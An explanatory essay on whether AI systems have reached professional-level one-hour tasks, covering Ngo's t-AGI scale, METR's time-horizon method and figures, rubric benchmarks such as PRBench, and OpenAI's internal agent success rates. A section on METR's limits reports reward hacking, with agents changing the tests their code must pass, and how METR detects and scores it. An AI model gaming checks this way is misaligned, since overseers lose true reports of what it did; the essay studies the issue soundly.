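# How close AI systems are to matching professionals on one-hour tasks

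## What a one-hour task is

A one-hour task is work that a competent professional with no special background on the case finishes in about an hour. Examples include a short legal opinion, a diagnosis and an exam paper. Researchers use the hour as a point on a scale of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, and they disagree about whether today's systems have reached it.

Legal research is a good example of a one-hour task because a regulator has specified what it involves. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, includes a legal research exercise in its qualifying exam, and the SRA's *Assessments in SQE2* describes the format. The candidate receives an email from a partner in a law firm who has to report back to a client on a point of law. The email comes with a set of sources, some of them irrelevant, and the point may lie outside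 the law that candidates have to learn. The candidate has 60 minutes to write a note with the legal reasoning, the main sources behind it and the advice that the partner should give. Markers judge whether the candidate identified the relevant sources, addressed this client's problem in clear language, applied the law correctly and fully, and noticed any question of professional ethics.

The exam tests people entering the profession, so a pass shows the competence of a new solicitor, not a specialist. The exam's exercises also show how varied an hour of legal work can be. Four of the six take an hour, including preparation, and two of those four need another person in the room. An assessor plays the client in an interview, and a solicitor plays the judge in courtroom advocacy. An AI system that works only in text can attempt the research note but not the interview, at least as the SRA runs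 it.

### Ngo's scale

One hour became a reference point in the debate because of *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, published in May 2023 by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. Ngo thought that a single yes-or-no threshold made less sense as systems came closer to it, so he proposed a spectrum with a level for each length of time t. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of intellectual work when each expert has only time t for a task.

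One-second tasks include answering a trivia question, recognising the object in a picture and telling whether a sentence is grammatical. One-minute tasks include answering questions about a short passage or video, looking up facts and using Photoshop to blur an image. A one-day AGI would have to write insightful essays, negotiate business deals, develop new apps, run scientific experiments and review scientific papers better than experts who had a day for each. The scale continues to a month and then a year, which Ngo thinks covers basically everything, since people can almost always break longer projects into parts.

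Ngo's examples of one-hour tasks are problem sets and exams, short articles and blog posts, therapy, online errands, learning the rules of new games, and most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing patients and giving legal opinions. An exam answer or an article is a text that someone can mark, but therapy is an interaction between two people, and online errands depend on websites that may not work as expected. In 2023, Ngo judged that existing systems were close to the one-minute level and a couple of years away from the one-hour level.

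He measures systems against experts because laypeople have little experience of most tasks. In his view, saying that a program beats "most humans" at chess or coding is not well defined, because most humans can barely do either, and it isn't very relevant. He thinks the exact threshold for "expert" matters much less than the choice to compare against experts rather than laypeople.

The definition requires a system to outdo experts on "most" tasks, but Ngo gives no rule for counting them. If a system outdid experts at exams, articles and legal opinions but failed at therapy and errands, whether it qualified would depend on how one weighed those tasks. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave his own timetable in the comments under the post, took each level to cover "pretty much all" relevant intellectual tasks of that length or less. On either reading, doing a single one-hour task well is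 not enough to make a system a one-hour AGI.

### Whose hour it is

Ngo's definition limits only the human's time. He told a commenter that the whole point of the framework was to compare what AI systems can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited amount. He also left aside how much computing power a system uses, because he expected the difficulty to be in doing a task at all and thought a system that could do it would nearly always need little computing power.

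"Takes an hour" refers to how long a person needs for the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on tasks that people have also done, has had to correct the misreading that it refers to the AI system's time several times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go and need to look up less.

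The systems in METR's tests are agents, which are AI models that act in steps, using tools such as a browser, files or code. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines agents as planning towards goals and adapting as they go, with little or no human oversight. Booking a train and then claiming the fare back requires an agent, but a chat model can read the partner's email and the sources and write one reply without being one.

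An agent's running time is a poor guide to the size of its task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two changes in the outside world, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a run may be long only because the agent kept failing.

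*ADEPTS* (2025), a later scale for agents with levels at a minute, an hour, a day and a week, counts only the time a person spends actively working, not passive waiting. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. In METR's sense, a long task is one whose later steps depend on what the earlier ones revealed.

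How long a task takes also depends on what the person already knows. One of Ngo's commenters had spent a month or two working out the design of an unusual kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), after which he could answer questions about it immediately, so the answers could be counted as taking either a second or two months. Ngo replied that the research was a one-month task, and that it was not a fair comparison to quiz a system on the questions one expert had been studying. METR similarly advises treating the time on its tasks as that of a new hire or a freelance contractor, not of someone who already knows the project. This is why the definition of a one-hour task includes the words "without special background on the case". An in-house lawyer who has handled the same client for ten years may need five minutes for the research note.

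### Three ways to test a system against the hour

Ngo's definition, read literally, calls for a contest in which experts and an AI system receive the same question, the experts stop after an hour, and judges choose the better answer without knowing who wrote it. The usual summary is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the judges rate the AI's work as good as the professional's or better. *GDPval* (2025), a test from OpenAI, comes close to this contest. Experts in an occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of finished work, some by AI models and some by a professional in that occupation, but the work was not done under a shared time limit. Such judging is slow and noisy. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

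In a second method, testers time or score skilled people on a set of tasks to get a human baseline, then run the AI system on the same tasks and count how often it succeeds. The system only has to do each task acceptably, not better than a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) summarizes such results as a "time horizon", the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. METR averages the times of people who finished. It leaves out failed attempts because, as a staff member explains in a note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), people often failed for irrelevant reasons. A task that many professionals fail can therefore still count as a one-hour task, whereas in a contest each of their failures would favor the AI system.

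A human baseline means little without knowing who the people were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems in chemistry and biology, says evaluators should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's.

The success-rate method works best on verifiable tasks, those whose result a program can check quickly, such as whether a repaired piece of software runs. A legal note has no simple pass-or-fail test, so testers increasingly score such work with rubrics, lists of criteria that a grader applies to an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the practice, describes a growing number of benchmarks that use rubrics as their main scoring method. It also cites a finding that graders became about 27% more accurate when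 expert-written criteria replaced model-generated ones.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in law and finance. Its 1,100 questions, written by 182 professionals, each come with a rubric of ten to thirty criteria that an answer either meets or does not. Meeting a criterion that is essential to an adequate answer earns eight to ten points, a welcome extra earns one to three, and a mistake that invalidates the whole answer loses eight to ten. An AI model grades the answers, and the better grading models agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. The best systems of late 2025 scored about 0.5 out of 1 on the full set. No lawyer's answer was graded the same way, so we can't tell whether a practising lawyer with an hour would have scored higher or lower. Unlike most rubric tests, *FinProBench* (2026) also uses its rubric to score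 a practitioner's own work on each of its twenty finance tasks.

A hypothetical example shows how much the results of these methods can differ. Suppose an AI system writes notes on twenty legal questions that each take a solicitor about an hour. It gets the decisive point right in thirteen notes, a success rate of 65%, which is above one half. In the other seven it misses that point, for example by overlooking that the client's claim lapses next week. On a rubric that gives the decisive point ten marks out of forty, the sound notes earn 36 each and the bad ones 26, because the bad notes are clear, well sourced and wrong about only one thing. The average is 81%. Other solicitors then compare each note with one that a solicitor wrote in the same time, without knowing which is which. The solicitors' notes get the decisive point right in eighteen of the twenty cases, and the judges prefer the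 system's note in only eight. The system therefore loses the direct comparison with professionals, which is the test Ngo's definition describes.

Harder questions can reverse this result. If the system finds the decisive point in eight of twenty notes, and solicitors limited to one hour find it in five, the system misses the 50% mark but may well outperform the solicitors.

Contamination can spoil any of these results. If test questions or their answers were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, cites a careful re-creation of a well-known maths test on which accuracy fell by up to 8%. The survey also describes a newer risk, that an agent with live web access may find the answer online during the test, even if the questions were uncontaminated when written. Akyürek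 and colleagues keep a set of questions private to watch for leaks. Published exam papers are probably among the material most likely to be contaminated.

People who have looked at the evidence disagree about whether AI systems have reached a one-hour horizon. Some say the systems have passed it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports METR's 2025 measurements, which gave OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of around 110 minutes. Others say the systems fall short of an hour in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that this work is far messier than the benchmarks and that AI manages much shorter stretches of it. Still others say there is no single horizon, since METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work.

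## The view that AI systems are past the hour

People who think AI systems have passed the one-hour mark rely mainly on METR's time horizons, which concern software work. The best system of February 2025 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. A year later, the best system had the same success rate at tasks that take around twelve hours. According to press reports of METR's newest results, from November 2026, the leading models' time horizons are about a working week.

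Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says that the leading models can now do tasks that would take an expert "about a full working week". *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, an economic commentary in Faster, Please! that followed METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, makes a similar claim in its title. A METR staff member made a more careful claim early in 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, after agents did better at a piece of work than their measured horizon suggested. The writer no longer found it very plausible that by the end of the year agents "would still struggle half the time at 24 hour tasks", and guessed that their horizon would exceed 100 hours. The guess covers only the sorts of software tasks that METR uses.

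METR doesn't claim that AI systems have passed the one-hour mark on work in general. It says a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can do every intellectual task a newcomer could do in two hours. Its chart is widely read, and many readers are less careful. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies compete for the highest horizon, and investors study the curve for signs of a slowdown. METR accepts free computing credits from the major AI companies but not money.

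### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems; HCAST, a larger collection of software, machine-learning and security tasks; and a set of much shorter software tasks. All are self-contained, and a program can score the result.

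For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took on the task when checking that it worked.

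The AI models then attempt the same tasks. A model only produces text, so METR runs it inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and passes the results back to it. METR uses a small separate set of tasks to choose the scaffold and fix technical faults, so that it doesn't tune the system to the test. It then runs the model in its scaffold six times on every task in the main set, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Reviewers check the runs for cheating before the results count.

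At this point METR has a human time and a success rate for each task. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log₂(h/t)))

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 has about a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task. The horizon is four times the length of the task, and log₂ 4 is 2, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2. Since exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, the chance of success is 1/1.30. The same model has a 50% chance on a 60-minute task, where the logarithm is zero, and about a 23% chance on a four-hour task.

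A curve like this is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR summary that introduced the method, reports that the time an expert needed for one of METR's tasks strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR's explanation is that agents often have the skill and knowledge for each step but fail at stringing many steps together.

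A model with a 50% horizon of one hour can do some one-hour software tasks reliably and others not at all, rather than having an even chance on each. METR found this pattern when it looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

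### From one hour to sixteen

The table gives the horizons of leading models on Time Horizon 1.1, the task set that METR introduced in January 2026. The ranges are confidence intervals, which METR calculates by randomly resampling the tasks and the models' runs many times and refitting the curve each time.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% horizon | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | April 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
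| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | December 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | May 2026 | 16 h or more | at the edge of what the tasks can measure |

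METR published the first four rows in January 2026, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, may or may not have reached one hour, since its interval starts at about half an hour. In this table, o3 is the first model whose whole interval lies above one hour. On METR's earlier task set, o3's interval started at 48 minutes, and GPT-5 was the first model whose whole interval was above one hour. So on software tasks like METR's, and at a 50% success rate, AI systems passed one hour between April and August 2025.

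The January figures are somewhat too high. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from following chance variations too closely. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Even with a 20% reduction, GPT-5's horizon would be almost three hours.

The choice of tasks made a bigger difference than this mistake did. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the first set, and 31 of them should take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also fixed or dropped tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. With the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Some of these changes are due to chance. When METR reran the old tasks on new testing software as a check, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to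 164.

Lower figures for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper. From 2019 on, the best horizon doubled about every 196 days, or grew about 3.6 times a year, whichever task set supplies the later points. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 on the old. For models since 2024, it is 89 days compared with 109. At 89 days, the horizon would grow about seventeenfold in a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates roughly tenfold growth a year and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argues that AI companies have been rapidly raising the share of their computing power that goes to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and can't keep raising it at that rate once the share is large.

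### The hour at 80% success

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for professional work, and METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. For most of 2025 this stayed well below an hour. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted from METR's report that GPT-5 raised the best 80% horizon to 25 minutes, from the 20 minutes reached by o3 and Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4.5 then doubled GPT-5's 50% horizon on the same tasks, to four hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, so it had improved mostly on long tasks.

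These pairs of figures determine the slope of each curve and the predicted success rate on a one-hour task. For GPT-5, the slope is close to the 0.6 of the worked example, and the predicted rate is about 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 has a flatter slope, about 0.4, and a predicted rate of about 71%. Someone who gave both models only one-hour software tasks would therefore have noticed only a small improvement, although the headline figure had doubled.

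The 80% horizon passed one hour in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was probably the first model to reach that length. METR added it to its chart on 20 February, with a 50% horizon twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Soon afterwards the best 80% horizon on the chart was an hour and ten minutes, and in April it was an hour and a half. The 80% horizon is better evidence for the view than the twelve-hour or sixteen-hour figures, because it concerns tasks near one hour long and a success rate that some employers might accept. By this measure, AI systems passed the hour most of a year later than they did by the 50% horizon.

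### The update of November 2026

By this time METR was running out of tasks the models couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged set nearly saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), posted on 20 November 2026, presented results for publicly available models on a new task set, TH2. The post concerns abilities that could speed up AI research, so its scope is narrower than professional work in general.

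TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The update also included tasks that call for judgement, at which the models did worse than people. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take people about a work week, and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

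A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is tenfold growth in a year. That rate falls between METR's January estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so it shows neither an acceleration nor the slowdown that some had predicted for 2026. If a work week is 40 hours, the best horizon doubled a little over five times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about once every three and a half months, which is consistent with the new figure. This check is rough because the two models were tested on different tasks.

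Tasks that take a work week are also hard to time. In January METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. The 40-hour figure for GPT-6 Astra's horizon depends heavily on such estimates, and the true horizon might be 20 or 80 hours. One-hour tasks have less of this problem because paying several people for an hour each is affordable.

Nine days after the update an independent analyst tested how much errors in the human times could matter. METR treats the average time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from very few people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable:

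- Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest.
- If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

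The last result is the most serious problem for anyone quoting an exact horizon, but it doesn't undermine the claim that AI systems are past the hour. GPT-5's January figure of 214 minutes falls to about 74 after subtracting a fifth for the March 2026 correction and dividing by 2.3. Dividing Claude Opus 4.6's twelve hours by 2.3 leaves more than five hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the true doubling time could differ from the published one.

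METR itself points out that hiring people who are new to each task probably also makes its human times too long. This makes the horizons too high for judging whether AI can replace an experienced member of a team, but it matters less for one-hour tasks, where the person is assumed to be a newcomer anyway.

### Limits that METR states

The measurements are least certain at the top of the range. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The interval for its horizon therefore runs from five hours to 66. David Rein, a METR researcher whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview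 in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any ranking of the newest models, but it gives little reason to doubt that they are past an hour, since even the low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is five hours.

Cheating is harder to deal with. An agent that can edit files may satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, for example by changing the test its code has to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for it with AI models, keywords and by hand, and several people then review the suspicious runs and decide on the final scores. For most models, these decisions haven't changed the results much. But for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR measured in June 2026, the horizon depended so much on how cheating was scored that METR didn't consider its figures robust.

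For example, suppose that on eight-hour tasks a model passes honestly in 40% of its runs, passes by cheating in 20% and fails in 40%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR throws those runs out. With a slope of 0.6, these rates give horizons of about five, thirteen and eight hours respectively.

None of the scoring choices is clearly right. An employer who asked for working software and got a doctored test would call that a failure, which favours the strictest scoring. But a model that cheats on a task may well have been able to do it honestly, in which case strict scoring understates its ability. The choice probably matters less for one-hour tasks, since a model with a horizon of several hours has less need to cheat on a task it can already do. That is only a guess about how models behave, though, and an agent may take a shortcut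 even when it doesn't need one.

The most important limit is that METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also unusually tidy, even for software work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He draws much of his case from METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A program must be able to score each answer, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. No task involves cooperating or competing with others. Few require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake severely.

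A defender of the view can reply that plenty of paid work does look like this, at least in programming, and that AI systems passed the one-hour mark on such work in 2025. METR had already drawn this distinction when it introduced the method in March 2025. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour, but METR wrote in the same summary that AI agents could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance.

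## The view that they fall short of the hour in real work

Sceptics accept that AI agents can finish hours of work on METR's tasks, but argue that agents can reliably do only minutes of the much messier work people give them on the job. METR itself said in March 2025 that it was unclear how the rapid growth it had measured corresponded to real-world impact. Outsiders had little data on this until September 2026, when OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how agents were changing research inside the company, including how often they succeeded at tasks of different lengths.

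### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

One of the two horizons that Naam compares for each company in *The Real World vs the Graphs* is the length of real task at which its agents succeed 80% of the time. He calculates this from the company's reported success rates and gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because researchers sometimes set agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools can fail. Naam labels only that figure as adjusted, which may account for part of the difference between the companies. Google's data come from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, which covers a single period and so can't show a trend.

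The other horizon is the one the same models would be expected to have on METR's benchmark. Naam estimates it from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five ECI points. If one model has a two-hour horizon, a model ten points higher should therefore have one of about eight hours. By this method, the benchmark horizon is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. For *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, he puts the overestimate at more than a hundredfold.

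Working back from Naam's ratios gives benchmark horizons of 8.8 hours for OpenAI and about six hours for Google. Both are extrapolations, since the longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. But the OpenAI figure fits METR's later result for GPT-6 Astra reasonably well. If that model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and its curve has a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon is about eight hours, or 30 times Naam's 16 minutes. If the 50% horizon is 20 or 80 hours, the ratio is 15 or 60. Naam's ratio of 33 for OpenAI is therefore too uncertain to treat as exact, but the gap is large under any of these assumptions.

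Naam accepts that some of the gap comes from whose time each side counts. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and he cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to its own researchers, a tenfold difference would reduce the ratio of 33 to 3.3. It would also turn 16 minutes of a researcher's time into 160 minutes of a newcomer's, well over an hour. A threefold difference would make it only 48 minutes. The ratios are therefore better evidence that benchmark horizons don't carry over to real work than that agents fall short on tasks that take a newcomer an hour.

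### What OpenAI's figures imply about an hour

A November 2026 update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* extended the data to October. Agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that these rates count tasks completed without human intervention.

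Fitting METR's curve to the two rates for each month gives a rough idea of how the agents would do on shorter tasks. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures. The other rows are calculations that place each group of tasks at the geometric midpoint of its range, about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
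| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied success on one-hour tasks | 46% | 63% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

Some time between March and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 50% of the time passed one hour on the company's own research tasks. The length they could complete 80% of the time was still far below an hour, so the sceptics' case depends on requiring the higher success rate. The implied success rate of 63% on one-hour tasks is close to the 66% that METR's curve predicts for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on one-hour benchmark tasks.

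The calculation also supports Naam's claim that the gap is growing. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicted. Between March and October, the implied 80% horizon rose by only about a third, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6 times. This may be because models fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password or an instruction that nobody could follow. Better models would then complete more of the long tasks while still failing some of the short ones.

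Two points on a curve are not much evidence for an 80% horizon, though. If the October rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2 hours 6 minutes and 2 hours 19 minutes, because it is much closer to the task lengths OpenAI reports on.

Allowing for impossible tasks raises the agents' 80% horizon, but not to an hour. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible for anyone, the agents' true success rates on the rest would be about 51% and 39%, and their 80% horizon would be 26 minutes. If a fifth were impossible, the horizon would be 44 minutes.

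Errors in the estimated task lengths could matter more, because people often underestimate how long their work will take. If every task took twice as long as estimated, both horizons would double. The 80% horizon would reach an hour through this error alone only if the tasks took almost four times as long as estimated.

Counting any intervention as failure is also a strict test, since a new hire who asks one sensible question and then finishes the job has not failed. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. If OpenAI counted any such work as successful, its rates are too high.

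### Which tasks the staff hand over

The agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. In OpenAI's data, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, in which a model learns from data, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching them and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar reports success rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If the monitoring tasks are short, that may explain some of the variation.

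Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, describing the September data, reports that writing research and infrastructure code was also by far the staff's largest use of agents. A researcher who mostly asks for code will see more failures than one who mostly asks for summaries of results, even if each job would take a person an hour.

This makes the overall rate sensitive to which tasks people delegate. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments. It repeats OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. Critics of Naam's argument can use this to explain the slow growth of the 80% horizon. Once agents can do the easy jobs, people give them harder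 ones, so the success rate rises less than the agents' ability does.

The effect could be large. Suppose half the tasks are monitoring, at 79% success, and half are writing code for running models, at 25%. The overall success rate is 52%. If the staff then switch to 30% monitoring and 70% code, the rate drops to about 41%, even though the agents are as good as before. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove this problem, because two three-hour tasks can be very different.

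People may also learn what agents are good at and stop giving them tasks they are likely to fail, which would make progress look faster than it was. And the data leave out work that staff never delegate. OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than the models at choosing promising research directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. If they keep most of that work, the agents' success rate on everything a researcher does in an hour is probably lower than their rate on delegated tasks. The published rates don't show which of these effects is largest.

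An AI system with a short time horizon can still be very useful. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. By October, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. More than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. Someone working this way can benefit from agents that often fail, as long as the failures are easy to spot and the successes save enough time.

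All of these figures come from AI research at two companies, where people have expert knowledge of the models, have very large computing budgets and work mostly on code. Lawyers and doctors might get worse results from the same agents, or better ones on tasks that depend less on a large existing codebase.

### Why benchmark tasks might flatter the models

If agents do much worse at real work than on METR's tasks, the cause must lie in the tasks or the human times. Witkin criticizes both in METR's first task set, from 2025. Of its 170 tasks, 66 took people 30 seconds or less and seven took at least eight hours. The other 97 came from HCAST, which therefore supplied nearly all the evidence about tasks of around an hour.

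METR had scored its tasks for messiness on 16 factors, such as whether the surroundings change while the agent works. Witkin points out that no model then tested succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks METR should have made this its main result, since METR itself says those tasks are more like real work. The figure covers tasks of all lengths from a minute up, so it isn't a success rate for one-hour tasks. It is also old, and the best models now have far longer horizons. Still, it shows that the models of early 2025 were worse at messy tasks than their success on less messy ones suggested.

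Witkin also suspects contamination. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which may have been in the models' training data. He traced 35 of the 46 families of related tasks in METR's horizon study to see how many had public solutions. Eleven did, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. But public solutions don't prove that a model memorised anything, and Witkin doesn't measure how much they raised the scores.

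Witkin's main complaint is about the people METR timed, whom it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. METR used 286 successful attempts on the 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Witkin calls it unscientific to generalise from so few people, all from the same circle, to software engineers as a whole.

He also objects to paying them by the hour, because slow workers earned more and slow human times make the AI models' horizons longer. METR's bonuses partly offset this. Anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task, and the fastest person received a further bonus of the full rate multiplied by that average. If a task takes an hour on average, someone paid $80 an hour would earn $180 for finishing first in 45 minutes ($60 in wages and $120 in bonuses) and $160 for taking 90 minutes ($120 in wages and a $40 bonus).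 A person who expected to be fastest therefore had good reason to hurry. But someone with no chance of winning the speed bonus would earn $120 for finishing in an hour, and $40 more for stretching the work to 90 minutes.

The recruitment could instead have made the horizons too low, if METR's contacts were unusually good engineers who finished faster than a typical professional would. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the METR paper's authors has answered its methodological critics and thinks the central findings withstand the criticism. ErnestScribbler's later check supports this view on the human times, and the factor of 2.3 that it allowed for is far too small to explain a ratio of 33. Witkin's points about messiness and contamination are harder to answer, because more accurate human times would not make the tasks more like real work.

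Even a much larger sample of engineers would leave out some of what makes office work difficult. Lee observes that real tasks are often connected to other tasks and that it's sometimes unclear what needs doing. The goal may change during the work, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good. All of these problems can arise in an hour spent on a client's vague request.

### Work that calls for judgement

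AI companies improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. It warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. This could explain why the same model does well on METR's original tasks but poorly on an hour of someone's actual job.

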